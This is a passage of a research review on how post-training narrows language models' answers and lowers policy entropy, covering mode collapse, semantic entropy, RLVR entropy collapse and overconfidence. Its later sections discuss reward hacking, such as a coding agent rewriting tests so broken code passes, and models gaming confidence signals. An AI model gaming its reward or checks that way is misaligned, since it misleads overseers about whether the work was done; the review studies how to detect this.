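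They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, by making Think answer without written reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, but the answers generally didn't become more varied. The narrowing was therefore in the model itself, not in the format of its output.

Varied wording can hide this kind of collapse. On story prompts, Think used more varied language to tell more similar stories. A measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model acting as judge also preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

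### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Answers can become less varied because the model has improved. Suppose a base model answers the same question sixteen times, giving the right answer eight times and a different wrong answer each of the other eight times. If the trained model is right all sixteen times, its answers are less varied only because it has stopped giving wrong ones.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

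| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions about format | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Code (MBPP) | 38% |
| Code (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of incorrect answers, while most of the loss on the instruction-following task came from acceptable answers becoming more alike. These results help explain why some researchers consider mode collapse harmful but others see it as ordinary quality control.

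The versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. But they answered only 50% to 61% of school mathematics questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Olmo 3 Think. Much of their extra variety on these questions came from wrong answers.

Less variety among correct answers still reduces the benefit of asking the same question several times. On the school mathematics questions, taking the most common of sixteen answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already accurate, so it had less room to improve. But on a set of algebra problems where two versions of the model were both about 49% accurate, the version with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from this method,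 while the other gained 7.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model tested, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### How alike are the answers of different models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models instead of one doesn't add much variety, because different models also give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail. They then measured how similar the responses' embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

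In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the same company produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to similar text could make human thinking more uniform over time.

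Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so their similarity will be high even if they express different ideas. Using responses from the original study, they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, and found a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what would be expected from answers with different ideas.

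In this test, between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers were still more alike than answers with different ideas, scoring above 0.8 about two to three times as often, but this gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

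The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. One version of the paper describes the responses as forming just two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Another version more carefully describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticize the first wording, labelled 2,150 of the original study's responses by what they compared time to. They found that 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving, alongside many rarer images. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the responses still varied little. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, which made it an unusually favorable example for showing that responses are alike.

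Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does it constantly may be copying human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. The two studies also don't isolate preference training as the cause.

Skobelev and colleagues do compare models with people, though on surveys and programming problems instead of creative writing. Their collision ratio is the chance that two independent model responses to the same prompt match, divided by the chance that two human responses match. If people split evenly between two answers, two of them agree half the time. A model that splits 80–20 gives the same answer twice 68% of the time, so the ratio is 0.68 / 0.5, or 1.36. A ratio above 1 means that the model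 is less varied than people.

Three of four small instruction-tuned models gave much too uniform answers to survey questions, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar two programs were instead of requiring an exact match, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human responses brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 on the programming problems, whether they started above or below it. This is compatible with the Olmo 3 results, since fine-tuning on varied human data should increase variety where a model has too little of it.

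### When all ten samples fall into one cluster

Mode collapse is a problem for semantic entropy, which is no better than guessing when all the sampled answers to a question mean the same thing. Models also repeat mistakes for other reasons, such as misconceptions in their training data. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tried to measure how much of the agreement among sampled answers comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

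Liu asked several open models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1, and counted how often all ten fell into one cluster.

| Model | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, aligned | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, aligned | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, aligned | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B, aligned | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, aligned | 0.5% |

The average number of clusters for Qwen3-14B fell from 9.3 to 3.6. On more than a quarter of the questions, its answers were all in one cluster, so a check based on repeated sampling would have no variation to measure. But Qwen3-14B is an outlier, and the other aligned models had far fewer such questions.

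The result also depends heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. For the figures in the table, Liu put two answers in the same cluster if the pairs of adjacent characters they shared made up at least 40% of all the distinct pairs in the two answers. This is a crude test of meaning because "She was born in 1820" and "She was born in 1840" overlap by 80% and would count as the same answer. When Liu grouped the same answers from Qwen3-14B by entailment, as semantic entropy normally does, only 6% to 9% of the questions had a single cluster.

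On the full set of 790 questions, grouping by embeddings gave a figure of 79%, compared with 40% for character pairs. But across 50 test questions, the cluster counts from two embedding models were almost uncorrelated. If both models were detecting the same collapse, they should at least roughly agree on which questions it affected, yet Liu treats their similar totals as independent confirmation.

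Another problem is that Liu reports the share of single-cluster questions rising from 28% to 55% when the overlap required for a match increased from 0.3 to 0.5. That can't be right under the rule described, because a stricter requirement can split clusters but can't merge them. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the large difference between the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, which Liu measured in the same way, is harder to dismiss.

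Short answers account for part of the agreement. Liu's main tests stopped each answer after 40 tokens. When a test on 50 questions raised the limit to 200 tokens, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 32% to 8%. The longer answers may not have disagreed about the facts, though, because they had more room to differ in wording, and a measure based on characters counts different wording as variety.

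Sampling at a higher temperature helped only a little. In another small test, the sampled answers fell into a single cluster for 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only about 0.51 on TruthfulQA, even though more than 90% of the questions had at least two clusters when answers were grouped by entailment. Single-cluster questions therefore can't be the main reason it failed, and the misconceptions that the questions target are a more likely explanation. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.3 clusters out of a possible ten, so nearly every question had an entropy close to the maximum. A score that is almost always high is no more useful than one that is almost always zero, so the base model's variety doesn't mean that the check worked better before alignment. Semantic entropy is useful when a model's sampled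 answers tend to agree in meaning if they are right and differ if they are wrong. Some training after pretraining may help produce that pattern.

When all the sampled answers to a question fell into a single cluster, token entropy was still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.5, or chance, for semantic entropy. Ma and colleagues found something similar with raw logits. Liu's explanation is that training narrows the choice between answers more than the choice between words. In the series of models that ends with Zephyr, average token entropy fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO, so about two thirds of it remained. Still, the signal is weak, and computing it requires output probabilities that the leading laboratories mostly no longer provide.

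Checks that use a model's confidence have a related problem. In the worked example, the model gives response A 98% of the time because 60% of raters preferred it. The 98% reflects an amplified preference and isn't evidence that A is true. Slocum and colleagues found that a Mistral model's confidence on two sets of multiple-choice questions was less well calibrated after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Soft Preference Learning made the confidence better calibrated than it was before preference training, and accuracy stayed about the same.

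The evidence for Liu's claim that DPO causes the single clusters is weak. In the Zephyr series, the number of single-cluster questions rose from 0 of 200 in the base model to 3 (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and 8 (4.0%) after DPO. The average number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each of the two stages, which suggests that they contributed equally. In the Tulu 3 series, the average number of clusters rose after DPO and RLVR. Qwen3-14B, which showed by far the largest effect, has no public version from between supervised fine-tuning and the later stages, so nobody outside its developer can tell which stage was responsible.

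The Olmo 3 results also make it hard to attribute the loss of variety to DPO in general, since Think lost 62% of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in DPO. The two studies measured different things, and Zephyr and Olmo were fine-tuned on different data. Any of these stages can probably make a model's answers less varied, depending on the data and on how varied the answers were beforehand. Anyone using semantic entropy should therefore test their particular model on questions like those it will face, and check how often all its answers to a question agree.

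### Views that a model stops expressing

Loss of variety makes errors harder to detect, but it can also be harmful when no answer is wrong. Slocum and colleagues use the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model starts out giving all four answers equally often, their formula for several options, with β = 0.1, predicts that after preference training it will recommend the minimum wage 99.996% of the time, so the 45% who chose another answer would almost never see their own view.

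The entropy of those answers is close to zero, as it would be if the question were about the capital of France. Low entropy on a disputed question may therefore mean that training has removed the alternative answers, not that the question is settled.

Questions about values were among those where Olmo 3 Think's answers lost the most variety, with a 78% loss on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. But by a separate measure, its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected different points of view or inconsistency. Their measures show how much variety a model has lost, but not which views have disappeared.

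A narrow default would matter less if users could easily change it. For example, a model might recommend recipes with meat by default but switch as soon as a user mentions being vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability to switch, which they call steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favor one side and tested them on unseen questions at regular intervals during training.

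With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The same happened with RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made the effect stronger. When the models wrote answers in their own words instead of choosing between two options, they stayed steerable for longer, but eventually became less steerable too.

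Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognize which answer belonged to the other side. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to match the answers to the two perspectives, so the problem was usually not a refusal to follow the instruction. After a short round of extra training on recognizing the two sides, Llama 3.1's recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its trained default. Some of this recovery may be due to the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

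Variety in a model's answers to neutral questions is therefore a poor guide to its steerability. Llama 3.1 favored the same side before and after the extra training, so its answers to neutral questions would have had low entropy both times. Yet it could adopt the other view only after that training. Testing whether a model can still express a minority view requires asking for that view directly.

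The experiment was deliberately one-sided. Commercial training has many aims and seldom pushes a model towards one answer on every question of a certain kind, so widely used models may lose much less steerability.

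## Why does entropy fall during reinforcement learning, and is the fall a danger sign?

During RLVR, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, policy entropy often falls close to zero early in the run. Some of this fall is desirable, since a model that has learned to solve a problem should be less uncertain about it. But policy entropy also falls when a model stops trying alternatives too soon, or becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

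### Rewarding what is already likely

Most of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.

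Reinforcement learning's effect on entropy depends on how likely the rewarded tokens already were. Suppose a model has two options for its next token, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If training favors the likely token and moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If it favors the rare token and moves them to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy rises to 0.61 nats.

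Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a general version of this:

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Here η is the size of the training step, π(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a) is its advantage. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, and rises when it is negative, meaning that rare tokens do.

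If the likely token in the two-token example has an advantage of 0.5 and the rare one has −2, the covariance is 0.55, so a step of 0.1 should lower the entropy by 0.055 nats. Computing the new probabilities directly gives a fall of 0.056. If the signs of the advantages are reversed, the entropy rises by 0.054.

This formula applies to natural policy gradient, an idealized training method. For the ordinary policy gradient, π(a) × A(a) replaces A(a). Both versions assume that the model has a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, but in a real network one update affects many contexts at once. Cui and colleagues therefore checked the result by training Qwen2.5-7B, and the fall in entropy closely followed the covariance. The covariance stayed positive throughout, because the model's more likely answers were also more often right, and it was larger on easy problems than on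 hard ones.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the mechanism by restricting which tokens they trained on. Entropy fell to 0.015 nats, the lowest of any run, when they used only tokens with positive or zero advantages, compared with 0.88 nats when they used only those with negative or zero advantages. Models sample likely tokens most often, so rewards mostly strengthen tokens that were already likely, and penalties mostly weaken them.

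### Falling entropy without learning

Some of the fall comes from the training algorithm and has nothing to do with which answers are right. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model close to the version that wrote them, it limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Under this rule, called clipping, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it passes the upper limit, or down once it passes the lower one. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it reaches the upper limit, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The upper limit therefore tends to hold back rare tokens that led to right answers.

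Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by using random rewards. Advantages are then unrelated to token probabilities, so the covariance is zero on average and the formula predicts no change in entropy. But the upper clipping limit still lowered entropy, and the lower limit raised it, because it stops training from pushing unlikely tokens down further. Both effects depend on most of the probability being on a few tokens, as it usually is in a pretrained language model.

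*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that clipping lowered entropy under random rewards, so a fall in entropy does not prove that a model is learning anything from its reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the numerical precision of the calculations can also considerably change how entropy moves during training.

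### Does a model have to give up entropy to become more accurate?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

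The researchers found that one equation fitted the runs closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the equation R = −a·e^H + b, R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching its predicted ceiling of b − a at H = 0. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, a model with an entropy of 0.5 nats would have an accuracy of 37%, and more training could not raise it above 50%.

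The equation, fitted to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, predicted their final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve, which suggests that the constants depend on the model and the data.

However, a good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes accuracy to rise. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve with two adjustable constants could fit them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data, and that the law may not be universal.

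Jin and colleagues tested the connection between entropy and performance by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level of about 0.37 nats. After an early dip, entropy recovered and fluctuated around that level. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems still rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% in an ordinary run whose entropy collapsed to 0.02 nats. Under the fitted law, a model with constant entropy wouldn't improve at all, so the law is better understood as describing training in which nobody intervenes to control entropy.

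An engineer also could not infer a model's accuracy from its entropy curve. Jin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, in models trained only on mathematics. For programming problems it was −0.89, so the models wrote better code when their entropy was lower. For following instructions it was 0.63, so higher entropy went with better performance. On four of the five mathematics sets it was close to zero, between −0.15 and 0.09.

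Chen and colleagues' results support the same view. Training on random rewards lowered several models' entropy and made them better at mathematics. But the researchers concluded that the fall in entropy didn't cause the improvement, and that making a model more deterministic is not enough to make it more accurate.

### How developers keep entropy up

The simplest control is to raise the upper clipping limit, which lets training increase the probability of rare tokens further. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, raising it from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented the collapse, and entropy rose during training. Reducing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse slightly worse, because training could then reduce the probability of unlikely tokens further. Both results agree with the theory of Park and colleagues.

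Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, explain why the higher limit helps. They estimated how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy. Updates that lowered it far outweighed the rest in the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 nats. Most of the updates that the upper limit blocked would have raised entropy, so a higher limit lets more of these through.

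Their own method balances the two groups directly. It multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, where

λ = (total lowering − total raising) / (total lowering + total raising)

If the updates that lower entropy add up to 3 units and those that raise it add up to 1, λ is 0.5. Each side then contributes 1.5 units, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero.

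An older approach adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found its size hard to set. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy stable without beating other methods, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept entropy stable, but it reduced accuracy.

A few tokens with very high covariance cause much of the fall in entropy, so Cui and colleagues designed two methods that act only on those tokens. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a random selection of them, equal to 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance (the top 0.02% or 0.2%, depending on the model). On seven sets of math problems, KL-Cov raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.6% to 40.6% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 45.8% to 52.2%.

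The table shows how some of these controls performed when Jin and colleagues tried them on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column gives the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
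| Lower bottom limit | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Bonus that holds the starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |

Entropy varies by a factor of more than 30 across these trained models, but their average accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. The method in the last row resembles the one Cheng and colleagues designed to encourage exploration, yet it produced one of the lowest entropies in the table, along with the highest accuracy.

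Entropy is more clearly related to how many problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. In all the runs Jin and colleagues report, those with an entropy below 0.02 nats solved at most 71.3% of the problems within 64 attempts, while those above 0.1 nats solved at least 72.0%. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model whose entropy has collapsed has lost some solutions it used to find occasionally.

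The choice of tokens may matter less than Cui and colleagues suggest. When Jin and colleagues ignored the updates for a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov.

Jin and colleagues found that entropy also fell further when they trained on fewer problems, and usually when the problems were more alike. Making more updates from each batch made entropy fall faster with the ordinary limits and rise faster with the higher upper limit.

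### When entropy explodes

Entropy can also rise out of control. An entropy bonus is largest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which would make the output random. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is an entropy of 11.5 nats, but text becomes incoherent at much lower entropy. If each token has a 1% chance of being badly out of place, a 500-token solution has a 99% chance of containing at least one such token, and the model then has to continue from it.

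Xu and colleagues warn that an entropy bonus can outweigh the reward signal, especially late in training, and make the updates unstable. The reward favors particular tokens, while the bonus favors any uncertainty, whether or not the alternative tokens make sense.

Trying to correct an entropy collapse can easily cause an entropy explosion. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes five attempts to train a search agent. In the first, entropy collapsed around step 30. The second and third ran into an "entropy-explosion trap", and in the fourth, raising the upper clipping limit wasn't enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and entropy oscillated by less and less. A monitor therefore needs an alarm for entropy that is too high as well as one for entropy that is too low.

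### Surer of right and wrong answers alike

For safety, the most important finding is that models became overconfident as their entropy collapsed. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong answers. Before RLVR with GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. After training, the model was more accurate, but the probabilities of both right and wrong answers had risen and the gap between them had narrowed, so its confidence was less useful for telling them apart.

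The researchers then changed the strength of the entropy bonus. A negative coefficient, which pushes entropy down, made the model even more overconfident and narrowed the gap further. Positive coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced both effects, and the larger one reduced them more. Across the runs, both effects were stronger where entropy collapsed more severely. This is better evidence than a correlation within a single run, because the researchers deliberately pushed entropy both up and down. It still doesn't prove that low entropy itself causes overconfidence, since the bonus changes everything the model learns.

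A confidence check that worked before RLVR may fail afterwards. Suppose a system flags answers whose average token probability is below 0.75, and right answers typically score 0.85 while wrong ones score 0.70. If training raises these scores to 0.96 and 0.93, the system no longer flags a typical wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.945 would help, but the gap between typical right and wrong answers has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.03.

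A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower AUROC, because the scores within each group may also have become less spread out. The measure also covers every token in a written solution, so it mostly reflects how sure the model was of each reasoning step, not of the final answer.

Methods that compare several answers, such as semantic entropy, may not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues found that the variety of a model's responses fell along with its entropy, which leaves less disagreement to detect. The model also became more certain on prompts outside mathematics, although the effect was stronger on mathematical ones. Developers who train a model on one subject should therefore test its uncertainty estimates on others too.

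### What an engineer can infer from a falling curve

Entropy could fall because the model is learning, because clipping is suppressing rare tokens, or because the training problems are too similar. An engineer needs at least one other measurement to tell these causes apart.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, combine entropy with the reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Their rule counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the agent has also stopped improving:

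H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

H and a are moving averages of entropy and of the answer score, u is the current training step, and w is the number of steps to look back. Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. Suppose the tolerances δ_H and δ_a are 0.10 and 0.02. If entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.25 nats while the score moves from 0.41 to 0.42, both conditions hold. If the score rises to 0.50 instead, the fall counts as normal learning under the rule.

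When the rule detects a collapse, training resumes from a checkpoint from before the collapse, with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and a learning rate a quarter lower. In the reported run, the agent went back to step 20. By step 25 entropy had recovered, and the agent scored higher on validation questions than it had when the original run continued.

That result supports the procedure, but one short run can't show that restoring entropy caused the improvement, since the learning rate changed at the same time. The rule also can't distinguish a collapse from training that has finished successfully, because entropy may fall and the score may level off in both cases. Only resuming from the earlier checkpoint can show whether there was more to learn. This can be worthwhile, as generating the answers for a single training step took up to 36 minutes.

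Low entropy can stop learning altogether, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* gives the expected variance of the rewards as

p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g

where p is the chance that an answer is right and g is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the variance is 0.22 when p is 0.5 but only 0.009 when p is 0.01. In the second case, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake can therefore get stuck with it.

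*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) also found that the amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning affects this risk. At step 10 of GRPO, a measure of the model's lowest token entropies was 4.3 times as high after one pass through the fine-tuning data as after 5.8 passes. By step 400, the ratio had grown to 12.3. The overtrained models could still solve most of the same problems, but produced the right solutions less often. The paper recommends watching how fast entropy falls early in GRPO instead of relying on one measurement beforehand.

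Entropy may also indicate how well a model can learn its next task. Petrenko and colleagues report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods performed better and remained easier to train in new environments.

### Entropy as a trace of memorized problems

Very low entropy on a test question might mean that the question was in the training data. Such contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. Common detection methods flag text that a model gives an unusually high probability. They work less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers without training the model to reproduce a particular text.

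In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first considered using low entropy as a sign of contamination. This was unreliable because, after reinforcement learning, entropy was also low on problems the model had never seen. They therefore developed Self-Critique, which tests whether the model can depart from its first solution.

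The test has the model solve a problem by choosing the most likely token at each step, then produce a different solution when given the first one. It compares the token entropies of the two solutions, position by position, and multiplies their similarity by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. If the similarity is 0.9 but one solution is twice as long, the score is 0.45. A high score suggests that the model is stuck on an approach that training rewarded.

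To evaluate Self-Critique, the researchers included some benchmark problems in the training data and left out others. Its average AUROC was 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B. Three standard methods based on token probabilities scored between 0.42 and 0.53, close to chance.

An AUROC of 0.70 is too low to prove that any particular problem was in the training data. Some of the tests were also very small, since each of the two mathematics competitions has only 30 problems, half of which the researchers added to the training data. The method is more useful for deciding whether to investigate a whole benchmark than for judging a single question.

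Self-Critique needs some token probabilities, so outsiders can't run it on most of the leading closed models. It can work without the full distribution over the vocabulary. On one of the competitions, the AUROC fell only from 0.716 to 0.702 when the researchers used the three most likely tokens instead of fifty.

### Does entropy reveal reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes. The evidence that policy entropy can reveal reward hacking is weak.

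Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey ways to detect hacking during training but don't list policy entropy as a signal. They include the KL divergence from the starting model, but consider it insufficient because it measures how far the model has moved, not whether the change is good. The same objection applies to entropy, since the entropy over cheating and not cheating is as low for an agent that cheats 99% of the time as for one that cheats 1%.

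Entropy would peak at 0.69 nats when the agent cheats half the time. This agrees with the covariance formula, under which rewarding a rare trick raises entropy at first and lowers it once the trick becomes common. But policy entropy is averaged over all the tokens in many responses, so a temporary rise at the few tokens where an agent decides to cheat could easily go unnoticed.

One paper, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), does connect low entropy with reward hacking. It trained three models with DPO, using different values of β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It then trained them further on an imperfect reward while measuring their true accuracy on school mathematics. The paper argues that a high β leaves a model with low entropy, and that such a model writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from, which makes the reward easier to exploit.

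In the first step of this argument, the paper's proposition states that entropy cannot rise as β increases, but its proof sketch derives the opposite, that entropy cannot fall. The sketch agrees with the formula from Slocum and colleagues, in which a larger β amplifies a preference less. A high β may still have led to more hacking in the experiment, but the theory doesn't explain why it would do so by lowering entropy.

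The rule of Tai and colleagues, which combines entropy with reward, could be misleading when a model cheats. Under that rule, a run counts as healthy if entropy falls while reward rises. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment, records both the reward a model receives and whether it really solved the task. Cheating began when true performance levelled off in two models and when it dropped in two others. Developers normally see only the reward, which cheating can keep pushing up.

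Measuring the behavior itself looks more promising. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few earlier training runs to learn how hacking develops, then simulates a planned run to predict the onset of hacking, defined as the point when at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. In coding experiments, its median error was 11.3% of the actual onset time. A higher initial rate of hacking didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset, so even a direct measurement of hacking can mislead a developer who takes it only once.

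## Can entropy be gamed?

A low entropy score is weak evidence if someone or something has pushed the entropy down. Training may reward a model for low entropy, so that it learns to be confident whether or not it is right. A model may also mislead people deliberately and consistently. An outsider may also tamper with a model. Researchers have altered a model's uncertainty without changing its answers, so a test of accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the change.

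### Rewarding a model for being sure

RLVR needs an automatic check that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, did without one. Their method, RENT, gives a response of T tokens a reward equal to its negative mean token entropy:

R = −(1/T) Σ_t H_t

Here H_t is the token entropy at position t. The researchers trained with GRPO, which scores each response relative to other responses to the same problem. Suppose four responses have mean entropies of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 nats. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the first response more likely, even if only the last one is right.

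Despite this, accuracy improved. The researchers trained six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions, one set at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with a control that rewarded the model only for writing its answer in the required format.

| | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
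| Competition problems (MATH500) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Harder competition (AMC) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| Hardest competition (AIME) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Average accuracy over the five sets rose from 50.2% to 57.7%. With the format reward, it reached 52.8%, so better formatting could explain about a third of the gain. Accuracy also reached 52.8% with a reward assigned at random.

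Except on GSM8K, the models were trained and tested on the same questions, though they never saw the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, RENT did slightly worse than the format reward for three of the six models and much better only for Mistral 7B (49.2% compared with 39.3%). Most of the models were already good at school arithmetic and had little room to improve, but the large gains in the table still come from questions the models had trained on.

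Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that the entropy of tokens near the end of a response predicted a right answer better than the entropy of those near the start, but the entropy of the final answer's tokens alone was a poor predictor. This fits the earlier point that written reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time the model states it.

Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that the method could fail catastrophically because a model can be confidently wrong, and that using it in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous.

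### How the gains develop over longer training

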